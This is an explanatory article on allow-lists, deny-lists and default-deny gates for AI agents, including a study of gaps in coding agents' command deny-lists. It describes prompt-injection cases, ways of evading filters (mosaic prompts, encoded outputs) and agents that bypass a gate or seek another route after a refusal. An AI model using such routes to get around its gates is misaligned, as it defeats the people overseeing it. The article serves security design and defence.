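# Allow-lists, deny-lists and pre-approval in high-risk AI deployments

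## What allow-lists, deny-lists and pre-approval are

A system with an allow-list may do only what is on the list, while a system with a deny-list may do anything that is not on it. Engineers have long used both to decide which programs may run on a computer and which traffic may enter a network. Companies that deploy AI systems now use these lists to decide in advance which answers a system may give, whom it may serve and what it may do on its own. Pre-approval is the process of building an allow-list, in which someone reviews an answer, user, purpose or action before the system permits it.

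Allow-lists and deny-lists differ in how they treat cases nobody anticipated. Suppose a company lets an AI assistant read and send its email, and the assistant prepares to send a spreadsheet of customer records to an address unknown to the company. A deny-list of, say, competitors and known fraudsters doesn't include the address, so the message is sent. An allow-list of staff, customers and suppliers doesn't include it either, so the message is blocked. The allow-list would also block a reply to a new customer who had just written in for the first time.

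### The gate and its errors

Either list needs a gate, the point in a system where software or a person checks a request, an answer or an action and passes or stops it. For the email assistant, the gate would sit between the model and the mail server. The model would propose a message, and ordinary code would check the recipient against the list and send the message only if the list allowed it. Telling the model in its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it) to write only to customers does not create a gate, because the model may ignore the instruction or an outsider may persuade it to do so. "The model is never the control," Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute write in guidance covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). A gate checks only the traffic that passes through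 it. An assistant that may write only to approved addresses but can open any web page could still leak the spreadsheet by putting its contents in a web address.

Default deny means blocking whatever nobody has expressly permitted. A gate fails closed if it blocks when a case is unknown or when the check itself breaks, and it fails open if it lets the case through. Designers have to decide separately what happens when the check breaks, and they do not always choose to block. Microsoft tells developers in its documentation for the Azure AI content filter (as of November 2025) that a request will still complete, unfiltered, if the filter is down or too slow. The response then carries an error message, so a developer could make the application fail closed by discarding the answer. Many systems also have a fallback, which is what the system does when it blocks a request, such as passing it to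 a weaker model or to a person.

A gate can err in two directions. A false allow is a harmful item that the gate lets through, like the spreadsheet. A false block is a harmless item that the gate stops, like the reply to the new customer. Allow-lists do not rule out false allows. An attacker who takes over a supplier's mailbox writes from an approved address, and a list that nobody prunes goes on approving people who left the supplier years ago. Six national cyber agencies warn, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), that incomplete or outdated allow-lists may give AI agents access beyond what anyone intended. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools and works through several steps without waiting for a person.)

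### Prompt injection and classifiers

The most likely reason an assistant would mail customer records to a stranger is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, to redirect what it does. A language model receives its instructions and the text it works on through the same channel, so it can treat a line in an incoming email as a command. The six agencies give the example of phishing emails whose planted prompts lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel agent that looks up flights through a compromised search tool. A note field in the search result contains an instruction to pay the attacker $500, and an undefended agent may follow it.

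A system can check an email address against a list, but no list could hold every wording of a free-text request. Developers therefore use a classifier, a model that sorts requests or actions into permitted and blocked by judging their content. Microsoft's filter runs classifiers over both the user's prompt and the model's reply, grades the text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-level severity scale, and blocks whatever reaches the level the customer has set. The filter is therefore a deny-list of categories. A classifier can also serve an allow-list, by admitting only what it recognises as belonging to a permitted subject. In both cases, the system wrongly blocks or allows content when the classifier makes a mistake. Microsoft trained and tested the four categories in eight languages and cautions that quality may vary in others, so a customer who chose the right categories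 could still have a filter that allows harmful text in Finnish.

### What an AI deployment can list

Five kinds of thing can go on a list: actions, network destinations, answers, topics and users.

Actions are the commands an agent runs and the tools it calls, together with their details, such as the recipient in the email example. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, sketches an allow-list of actions for a coding agent. The agent may run the project's own build and test tools, read the version history and edit files inside one project folder, and it must ask before doing anything else. Network destinations are the machines an agent may contact. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, recommends default deny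 for all outgoing traffic.

Of the five, a list of answers most restricts what a system can say. Somebody writes or reviews each reply beforehand and the system only chooses among them, so it cannot produce a harmful sentence that no reviewer saw, though it can still choose the wrong reply. A list of topics is coarser. A company might let its assistant discuss only deliveries and invoices, or a developer might block a whole field such as virology. Topic lists work poorly for dual-use knowledge, which is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask an identically worded question, so the wording alone cannot distinguish them.

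An allow-list can also specify which users an agent will answer. NVIDIA's red team found several agents that held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. Agents that ignored everyone outside an explicit list were much harder to attack. A list of users can also relax restrictions. Microsoft, for example, lets only customers it has approved switch its content filters off entirely. This kind of arrangement is called verified access when someone has checked the users' identity and purpose.

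Approval may come once, when an item goes on the list, or each time the item comes up. For actions that would break an agent's isolation, such as opening a new network connection, the NVIDIA red team's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls for approval every time and rejects the common shortcut of approving an action once and letting it run from then on. Asking every time can cause approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many requests start approving them without reading them.

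### Where the idea comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion", an idea the paper credits to E. Glaser in 1965. The paper gives two reasons for it. First, the designers of a large system will think too little about some objects, and it is safer to deny access to those by default. Second, mistakes are easier to notice, because a mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which quickly gets noticed when people can't do their work, whereas a mechanism that excludes tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

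This reasoning assumes that a person who is wrongly refused access will complain. An AI agent may instead look for another route to its goal, in which case the mistaken refusal goes unnoticed, just as mistakenly granted access does. Saltzer and Schroeder also require "complete mediation", which means that the system checks every access to every object. Whether the system actually does this matters a great deal with agents. Their glossary also has a term for pre-approval, "prescript", which is a rule that someone must follow before getting access. Such a rule allows for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

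Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, objects that the 1975 principle assumes, without saying so, that the system's job is to give out information. Unlike refusing information, refusing control of a machine may change the state of the world. In Massacci's example, the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, faulty sensors misled the anti-stall software, which kept control and put the aircraft into a dive as the pilots tried to take control back. Refusing an email assistant's request mostly causes a delay, but failing closed could cause an accident when an agent runs a heating plant.

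The best-known polemic on the subject is Marcus Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). The first two ideas on its list are "Default Permit" and "Enumerating Badness", Ranum's name for keeping deny-lists. Ranum argues mainly that legitimate programs are easier to track because there are far fewer of them. A typical antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. Ranum also reports persuading a client with an online banking site to block all traffic that did not match a complete list of well-formed web addresses, after which the site held up well. Some executives object that their networks are too complicated for anyone to list everything legitimate, and Ranum replies that a technology chief who cannot say what the technology is doing has a bigger problem. That reply is fair for installed software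 but much weaker for an AI model that takes questions in ordinary language, because harmless requests are as countless as harmful ones and an allow-list is no longer the shorter list.

Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, turned the idea into official advice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They use the older words whitelist and blacklist, and add a graylist for items not yet judged good or bad, which a system might handle by asking the user or alerting an administrator. Much of the guide concerns how the gate recognises a listed item. File names are unreliable because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a harmless one. An email assistant that recognises suppliers by display name has the same weakness. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's exact contents, is very reliable, but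 it changes with every update, so a patched program is treated as unknown until someone adds the new hash.

They strongly recommend allow-lists for machines in high-risk environments, where security matters more than unrestricted use. They advise ordinary offices to weigh the benefit against the disruption, and consider the method generally infeasible for unmanaged home computers. Organisations that adopt allow-lists will need dedicated staff to maintain them.

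### The claim

The claim at issue is that the same recommendation applies to AI, so allow-lists should replace deny-lists where the possible harm is greatest. A deployment counts as high-risk if a single false allow could cause severe, irreversible or widespread harm and an adversary can keep trying. Irreversible acts can also happen without an attacker, as in a low-stakes case that the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to in August 2026. An AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not reverse the change.

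If a gate stops 99 of every 100 attacks, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 defences tested.

Several practitioners already hold the claim, or something close to it. Thakker accepts a short deny-list as a first step for a new team, but would use an allow-list for any agent with a terminal, arguing that the agent will always find a command nobody thought to forbid. Rittenhouse and Johnson say the most critical pattern in agent security is to deny tool calls by default. Both judgments are based on experience, without measurements to support them. Zhang and colleagues, who also want to apply the 1975 principles to agents, doubt that fixed, handwritten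 lists can keep up with an agent whose plans change mid-task. The six cyber agencies are more cautious and would have organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so there would be no highest-risk agents that needed a list.

Replacing a deny-list is also different from adding an allow-list above it. If the company with the email assistant replaces its deny-list, it drops its list of fraudsters and relies only on its list of approved recipients. If it adds an allow-list instead, the assistant can email only approved recipients and the deny-list still applies to those emails, so a message to an approved supplier is still blocked if the payroll is attached. The six agencies recommend both an allow-list of tools and deny-lists as hard constraints. Keeping the deny-list can only block more, so the case for dropping it would have to rest on the upkeep it needs or the false confidence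 it gives.

However, having both lists does not guarantee default deny. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in coding agents. The gate checks the deny-list first, and the allow-list lets harmless commands run without approval. The user or a second AI model decides whether to run commands on neither list. The allow-list in this design saves the user time, but whether an unforeseen command runs depends on who reviews it and how carefully.

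## The theoretical case for blocking by default

Let H be the set of harmful items, D the deny-list and A the allow-list. A deny-list lets through the harmful items that nobody listed (H ∖ D), while an allow-list lets through those that somebody approved by mistake (H ∩ A). A novel attack is on neither list because nobody has thought of it yet, so it gets past the deny-list but not the allow-list.

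In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Ranum gives a small example from writing log-analysis software for a firewall in 1994. The first version searched for log entries known to be bad. The second discarded entries known to be uninteresting and reported the rest, which turned up errors that Ranum would never have thought to look for.

The lists also differ in what a reviewer has to check. A deny-list is safe only if it includes everything harmful (H ⊆ D), and to confirm that, a reviewer would have to examine everything not on it. An allow-list is safe if it contains nothing harmful (A ∩ H = ∅), which a reviewer can confirm by reading the list. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this to text. If a provider limits a model's outputs to a small set of templates, people can vet every template, but nobody could vet every possible output of a model that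 writes freely.

Not every allow-list beats every deny-list. If a harmful item is on both lists, such as the email to an approved supplier with the payroll attached, the allow-list lets through something the deny-list would have stopped. The only harmful items that get through a gate applying both lists are those that someone approved and nobody denied, (H ∩ A) ∖ D.

### When the argument holds

The set argument depends on five conditions, any of which can fail in an AI deployment: someone can list the good cases, the gate matches items exactly, no entry is broad enough to include harmful cases, permitted steps do not combine into harm, and nothing can bypass the gate.

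Ranum could easily list the good cases because he had about 30 programs. This is much harder for an agent whose plans change as it works, which is why Zhang and colleagues distrust fixed lists. In theory, a list that omits half the legitimate work still stops a novel attack, but people who can't work ask for exceptions, and an administrator tired of adding entries one by one will add a broad one. The list then grows until it contains harmful items.

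One remedy is to write a new allow-list for each task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that is asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before it reads anything, the assistant commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, so an instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third. This approach does not work well when the assistant must see the result of one command before choosing the next.

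A gate that matches requests only approximately accepts some that nobody approved. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture retailer's chatbot that compares each customer's message with a list of approved requests. It converts both texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and accepts the message if the embeddings are similar enough. An attacker can craft a message that is similar enough to be accepted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the approved requests are presumably all safe to carry out. But that helps only if the system carries out the approved request and discards the customer's wording, because handing the original message to the model would also hand it the attacker's text.

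An allow-list entry can be too broad even when matching is exact. An entry that permits "email the boss" permits every email anyone could write to the boss. In the calendar example, the planted instruction cannot change the recipient but can change the message. Restricting an assistant to colleagues' addresses would keep data inside the company, but the assistant could still ask a colleague to approve something dangerous or ignore a security alert. A list of terminal commands has the same weakness, because a harmless-looking file-search command may run arbitrary code if the system does not sanitize its arguments.

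Designers can make the entries narrower. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a gate that records which values each tool received in earlier harmless runs, so that an entry names a tool, an argument and a value. The gate uses this record for calls that its other rules leave in doubt. If a value is not in the record and the gate can't trace it to a trusted source, the call stays "ambiguous". A gate like this would catch an email to a stranger's address, but it would also treat an email as ambiguous if a new customer had supplied the address in a message.

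A series of permitted actions can also produce a result that nobody would permit. An agent allowed only to find and move files can move sensitive ones to a public network drive. Reviewing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 permitted actions make 3.2 million different sequences of five steps. With text, a user can request the harmless parts of a harmful answer in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. The gate checks each part without access to the others. However, this method only works for users who know how the parts fit together.

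Glukhov and colleagues show that, in the extreme case, two permitted answers are enough to extract a forbidden text. The user tells the model to let one answer stand for 0 and the other for 1, then extracts the text one bit at a time. This would require a model that follows the instructions precisely and a gate that lets the instructions in, so an allow-list of questions would prevent it but an allow-list of answers would not. No general solution exists yet for agents. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that limits on combined actions are one of the two main unresolved gaps.

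The other is enforcement while the agent runs, which affects whether the agent can bypass the gate. Many systems give an agent a broad credential at the start and trust it from then on. An email assistant that holds the mail server's password could write a short script that sends messages without passing the gate, and neither list would then have any effect. Surapani and colleagues argue that each tool call should be decided separately, based on the particular action and on whose authority the agent is taking it. Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement, in which each task gets a new agent that starts with no personal data and must request every item through a filter.

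### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can keep trying is likely to find even a small gap in a deny-list. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a gap of the kind Chen and Lin looked for in real coding agents, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one, as calculated earlier. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, the attacker has a 50% chance of success after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after 299.

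An attacker can offset improvements to the deny-list by making more attempts. If its maintainers close 90% of the gaps, so that p falls to 0.1%, then 100 attempts succeed only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 attempts bring the figure back to 63%, and the extra 900 may take almost no effort for an attacker with a script. Against an allow-list that meets all five conditions, p is zero, so more attempts don't help.

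Real attempts are rarely independent. Variations on one trick tend to fail together, which makes 63% too high, while an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. A defender can also limit n, for instance by suspending an account after ten blocked requests, but this works only if it is hard to open another account. An attacker can search for a single careless entry in an allow-list in the same way, but the people who maintain the list can look for the mistake first because the list is finite.

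### When an allow-list is worth its cost

An allow-list that stops more attacks usually stops more legitimate work as well. A short calculation shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, m the false allow rate (the share of harmful requests that the gate lets through) and f the false block rate (the share of harmless requests that it stops). Let L be the loss from each false allow and c the cost of each false block. The expected cost of a gate, per request, is then

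qmL + (1 − q)fc

Write mD and fD for the deny-list's error rates, and mA and fA for the allow-list's. The allow-list is cheaper when

q(mD − mA)L > (1 − q)(fA − fD)c

The left side is the harm that the allow-list prevents and the deny-list does not, and the right side is the additional legitimate work that the allow-list blocks.

As an invented example, suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose also that the deny-list lets through 10% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones, while the allow-list lets through 1% and blocks 20%. The results for a million requests would be as follows.

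| Invented example, per million requests | Deny-list | Allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests let through (of 100) | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked (of 999,900) | 9,999 | 199,980 |

The allow-list prevents 9 harmful events but causes 189,981 additional false blocks, or about 21,000 for each event prevented. It is therefore worth using if L is more than about 21,000 times c. If a false block wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, a false allow would have to cost more than about $21,000. A chatbot that might say something embarrassing is unlikely to cause a loss that large, but an agent that can wire money or shut down a hospital's records could cause one many times larger.

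The threshold is so high mainly because harmful requests are rare. Nearly all the requests that could be blocked are harmless, so each prevented harm has to outweigh thousands of wrongful refusals. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, as might happen on a service under constant attack, the threshold would fall to about 209. At 1 in a million, it would be about 2.1 million.

The allow-list's false block rate matters just as much. If the task is narrow enough that the list wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests instead of 20%, the threshold drops from about 21,000 to about 1,100. An allow-list may therefore be justified at fairly modest stakes for an agent that does one well-defined job, but may not be for a general assistant even at stakes many times higher.

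The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, reaches a similar view from everyday cases. Only the few people who hold keys can enter an office, while a casino admits everyone except the people in its black book, because almost all its visitors are welcome and turning them away costs money. Schneier also raises a problem that the formula omits, the power of whoever keeps the list. Schneier thinks manufacturers restrict phones and game consoles to approved programs mainly to control the market, and present the restriction partly as a security measure.

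False blocks can cause serious harm too. Massacci, who objects that refusing control may itself be dangerous, also describes a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, that lost its internet connection during an attack. The heaters kept rebooting in failed attempts to reconnect until the heating shut down. Residents spent a week in the cold before someone reconnected the system by hand behind a firewall. If a refusal can cause that much harm, c may be as large as L, and no allow-list with a higher false block rate would come near the threshold.

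A company that counts only its own losses will choose deny-lists too often, because it bears most of the harm from false blocks itself, through lost customers, whereas a false allow may hurt strangers. The formula also treats every request separately, but for some harms, such as the leak of a secret, one false allow is enough. At the invented rates, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts is almost certain to beat the deny-list. The allow-list, with its 1% false allow rate, slows the attacker considerably, but the attacker still has a 63% chance of beating it.

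### Free text

The hardest objection to allow-lists for AI is that nobody can list every acceptable text in advance. A useful assistant has to answer questions that no one has asked before, so a list of exact wordings would block nearly everything. The gate would have to classify text by its meaning instead of checking it against a list.

Judging meaning has limits that engineering cannot remove. Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem (1953) to show that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is permitted. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, so they add a second argument. A forbidden text is still forbidden when someone encrypts it for a reader who holds the key. If the reader's keys are unknown, any innocent-looking output might be a forbidden text in disguise. A gate designed to account for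 this would have to permit everything or nothing. The second argument assumes that the model can carry out any such encryption on request, which a model with a code interpreter may well be able to do.

Defenders of allow-lists have three replies, and each gives up a different part of the original guarantee.

An allow-list can cover answers instead of questions. The system then accepts any question but replies only with text that someone has reviewed. Glukhov and colleagues suggest using templates with blanks. In their example, an assistant summarises incoming email by choosing a template such as "[sender] requests a meeting on [date]" and filling it in. An encrypted message would almost never match a template by chance. If the questions also come from a fixed list, and the model always gives the same reply to each, the company could replace the model with a lookup table.

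A system that replies only with pre-approved templates sends no unreviewed text except what fills the blanks. It cannot guarantee that the answer fits the user's question, and it has no answer on matters the reviewers did not foresee. It suits a service that receives the same few hundred questions repeatedly.

An allow-list can instead cover actions and leave the words unrestricted. In the simplest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model translates a customer's request into one of a few fixed actions, such as fetching a link to the last order or pointing the customer to the password settings. The model never sees what the action returns, so text planted in the results can't redirect it. Whatever the customer writes, the worst outcome is an approved action at the wrong moment. The design is less flexible, though. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to an assistant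 that sorts a user's files, they find that it removes most of what made a language model useful for the job.

A list of allowed or blocked actions can prevent harm caused by an action, such as making a payment or deleting a database, but it does not control what the system says. It cannot stop the system from giving instructions for making a poison, for example, because the only action involved is replying to the user.

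The last reply is to use a classifier that blocks when it is unsure. The company decides how confident the classifier must be that a request is harmless, and the gate stops everything below that level. Unlike the other two replies, this lets the assistant discuss subjects nobody listed. Blocking when unsure stops requests that look strange, but it cannot guarantee protection against novel attacks, because attackers will look for requests that the classifier confidently misjudges. For example, the furniture retailer's chatbot could use a classifier that checks whether a message is about furniture. Someone could put a question about sofas and a forbidden question into one message, and the classifier might accept both because it can give only one verdict per message.

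*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can't be protected by a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model itself. The proof concerns faster filters because a filter as powerful as the model would raise the same question of trust. Anyone who writes a prompt makes many arbitrary choices of wording, and an attacker can make them in a pattern that encodes a harmful instruction. The instruction is locked in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computing to open. The model has enough computing to open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

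Ball and colleagues constructed the model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that works for every model, but does not show that filters fail on the models companies now sell. Where the theorem applies, a filter cannot distinguish disguised prompts from innocent ones, so it blocks both at about the same rate. If it blocks 20% of innocent prompts, it blocks about 20% of the disguised ones and lets the other 80% through. A stricter threshold would stop more attacks, but it would block innocent prompts at the same higher rate.

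The proof also requires a great variety of innocent prompts, so it does not appear to apply to a short, exact allow-list. A choice among 500 approved requests carries about nine bits of information, far too few to hide a puzzle in. A classifier for free text lacks this protection. A company can make classification easier by screening for a whole subject, as Anthropic did with biology in Claude Fable 5, instead of for harmful intent, but the classifier then blocks many harmless questions on that subject.

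The damage a classifier's mistake can do depends on how the system uses its output. If the classifier picks from a list of reviewed answers or fixed actions, a mistake produces the wrong item from that list. The range of possible harm is wider when the classifier decides whether to pass a stranger's text to a model that can write anything, because a mistake can then lead to any output the model can write.

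## What a study of real deny-lists found

An attacker needs only one gap in a deny-list. In June 2026, Chen and Lin measured how common gaps are in the deny-lists that developers write for coding agents. They collected 1,709 lists from the code-sharing site GitHub and found that most failed to block something the developers apparently wanted to block.

### The three-list gate

A coding agent does much of its work by running commands in a terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer. Its gate refuses commands on the deny-list, runs those on the allow-list and refers all others to the user or a second AI model. Chen and Lin call this remainder the ask-list, which nobody has to write out. Users can extend the allow-list as they work by telling the agent not to ask about a command again.

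Products differ in the details. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write their own ask rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. This order applies however specific the rules are, so a company that denies all use of a cloud provider's tool can't then permit the tool's harmless command for listing files.

Chen and Lin call the deny-list the "load-bearing" part of the gate because users approve nearly every request they see. If they are right, a harmful command that gets past the deny-list will probably run. The argument is weaker when a second model reviews the requests, because a model doesn't get tired of prompts. It can still misjudge a command or be misled by text written to deceive it.

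### How the study worked

The 1,709 lists contain 13,332 rules, or about eight each. Chen and Lin drew 1,000 of the lists, all for Claude Code, at random from 24,453 projects to keep the experiment short. Another 573 are for OpenCode, an open-source agent, and 136 are for OpenAI's Codex. About 95% of the lists come from projects with fewer than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to show approval. The sample therefore represents ordinary developers much better than it does, say, a bank's security team, whose lists would be in private files. It also leaves out agents whose users keep their lists on their own machines.

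The study covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions (who may read, alter or run the file) and changing the owner. Chen and Lin chose these because software can check their effects afterwards.

The study's main measure is how often deny-lists fail to fully block what their writers meant to block. Let H now be the set of commands that can perform some operation, such as reading a password file, and let D again be the deny-list. Chen and Lin treat a list as aimed at the operation if it blocks at least one command in H (H ∩ D ≠ ∅), and as incomplete if it also leaves at least one command in H unblocked (H ∖ D ≠ ∅). The failure rate for an operation is the number of incomplete lists divided by the number aimed at it. One project's list, for example, had six rules that each stopped a common program from displaying environment settings files,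 where developers often keep passwords. The list's writer plainly wanted to keep the agent from reading those files, but other programs on the same machine could also display them.

To find the members of H, Chen and Lin built a tool called ShellSieve. It gives a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the documentation for each program in a standard installation of Debian, a version of Linux. The model proposes operations that the program might perform and how to invoke them. ShellSieve then runs each proposal in a sandbox, where it can do no damage, and checks whether the effect occurred. To test whether a program can read a file, ShellSieve puts a random marker in the file and looks for it in the program's output. If a proposal fails, the model receives the error message and may correct the proposal, up to five times. Chen and Lin applied the same procedure to the entries of each deny-list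 to find out which operations the list blocks.

Language models often invent options that a program doesn't have, so ShellSieve runs each proposed command and counts only those that have the intended effect. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, which an attacker could easily afford.

### How large the gaps were

For each operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block it missed at least one way to perform it. The rate stayed above 44.4% for every operation when Chen and Lin grouped the projects by popularity, and above 46.2% when they grouped them by agent. Lists from the most popular projects did best on four of the seven operations. But only 11 lists came from projects with 1,000 stars or more, so a rate of 44.4% in that group could mean as few as four lists out of nine.

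A professionally maintained deny-list had the same problem. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reviews commands in place of the user. A built-in deny-list of 19 entries is meant to send programs that can run arbitrary code to this model, even if the user has put them on the allow-list. Chen and Lin found that the deny-list omitted a standard program with the same ability, and reported this to Anthropic.

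A list that misses one command counts the same in the failure rate as a list that misses 200, so the number of commands an author would still have to block is more informative.

| Operation | Fewest additions needed | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
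| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner | 7 | 11 | 12 |

A few of the lists that targeted reading blocked it completely, and the rest each missed at least 200 commands. Given that gap, the complete lists probably used a sweeping rule, such as denying the terminal altogether, instead of 200 separate entries. To fully block every operation it targets, a list would need 180 more commands on average, and the worst list would need 603. (The average is lower than the figure for reading alone because not every list targets reading.) The work would also never be finished, because each newly installed program may add another way to perform a blocked operation.

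Changing permissions is the exception, because an author would need only about three more entries on average, and never more than 13, to block it. A deny-list can therefore work where there are few ways to perform an action. Most authors who tried to block permission changes still left a gap, but they could have closed it in minutes with a list of the missing commands, which a tool like ShellSieve could provide. But counts from a standard installation may be too low for a developer's own machine, which usually has much more software.

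### Why authors leave gaps

Chen and Lin tested three possible causes. One is that list authors don't know the rarer commands. They estimated how well known each command is from its rank in the Debian Popularity Contest, a survey of which software people use. Rarer commands were much more likely to be missing from the lists, especially commands for reading, writing and creating files. For deletion commands, popularity made almost no difference.

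List authors may also leave a command off on purpose because they need it for something harmless. To test this, Chen and Lin compared 35 commands that can perform several of the seven operations with 109 that can perform only one. The median versatile command got past 664 lists, and the median single-purpose command got past 281. Chen and Lin consider the explanation confirmed, but the comparison can't show what list authors intended. It adds up the gaps across all seven operations, so a command that can perform more of them has more chances of being counted, even if no list author considered it. Interviews with list authors would have been better evidence.

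The explanation is still plausible. If deny-lists omit versatile commands because people use them every day, then each one added blocks some legitimate work, on top of the tedium of completing the list. The deny-list gradually loses its main advantage over an allow-list.

Chen and Lin rejected the idea that list authors miss commands because the relevant ability is hidden. They checked short community-written summaries of each program's most common uses. Of the commands whose summaries mentioned an operation, 40.1% were gaps in some list, against 5.7% of the others. If hidden abilities were the problem, most of the missed commands should have been ones whose summaries didn't mention the operation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most programs whose summaries don't mention deleting files, for example, can't delete files and so could never have been gaps. A fairer test would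 include only commands that can perform an operation, and check whether list authors overlook the obscurely documented ones more often.

### What the figures can support

Chen and Lin assume an attacker who has read the deny-list and already controls which commands the agent proposes, for instance through prompt injection. That is a reasonable assumption for lists that anyone can look up on GitHub, but it means the percentages describe what a capable attacker could do, not how often anyone does it. A deny-list full of gaps may still prevent many accidents, since an agent with no attacker behind it will mostly use the common commands that list writers think of. Similarly, according to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule in its own product covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces but "isn't a security boundary around the program". The study did not measure how often an agent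 that is refused one command tries another for the same purpose.

The counts are lower bounds, because the model that proposed alternatives surely missed some and Chen and Lin counted only commands that achieve the effect by themselves. The failure rates, however, could be too high, because Chen and Lin inferred each deny-list author's aims from the rules. Suppose an author blocks a programming language so that the agent can't run arbitrary code. Chen and Lin treat that list as also aimed at reading, writing and deleting files, and then find it incomplete for each. The author may not have meant to stop the agent from reading files. Such misreadings would affect the estimated share of authors who wanted to block every command that can read a file, but not the number of those commands.

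The study did not test network operations, because doing so would have required simulated servers. This is a serious omission for anyone worried about theft, since most of the harm from an agent reading a password comes after the password leaves the machine, and a default-deny rule for network connections might keep it from leaving.

The study also did not test allow-lists, so its finding that deny-lists are weak is not evidence that allow-lists are strong. Versatile programs are a problem for both. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) ran the same harmful commands through the gates of eight coding agents. Six of the agents let more commands through under a broad allow-list with deny rules than under a narrow, read-only allow-list, but all eight let some through even under the narrow list.

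Little other research of this kind exists. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and classed only two as measuring whether deployed policies work. One was Chen and Lin's, and the other drew on 290 public reports of misuse. None of the papers proposing isolation or access control had retested its defence against the gaps ShellSieve finds. Developers who want to replace a deny-list with such gaps therefore have few comparable figures to help them choose an alternative.

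### Rules and filters for text

Many developers never write a deny rule and instead put the prohibition in plain English in an instruction file, which the model reads when it starts work. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code to find how many of their security rules the product could enforce with a built-in control. A language model classified 870 passages as security rules, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample of its judgments. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be.

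A ban on publishing a software package can become a deny rule because the gate can detect the command, but a ban on putting customers' secrets in logs can't, because the gate would have to detect a secret. Unless the developer adds a check, a rule like the second depends entirely on the model's reading of it, and the file doesn't show which rules are enforced. Yan did not test how well models obey the unenforced rules. The low figure partly reflects a strict definition, which excludes any control that would also block many safe actions. A company willing to accept those false blocks could enforce more of its rules than the figure suggests.

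In July 2026, NVIDIA's red team reported on six months of testing AI agents, including attempts to get past rules of this kind. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. The most common protection was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging inputs or outputs. The testers defeated both on several systems. They attribute this to the use of a language model as the enforcer in each case, which makes the protection as unpredictable as the model. The report gives no success rates, so its findings rest on the testers' experience rather than on measurements. The testers also say that command allow-lists offer limited protection by themselves, because ordinary software development tools are so powerful. Where an agent must have a terminal, they recommend a strict allow-list inside an isolated environment.

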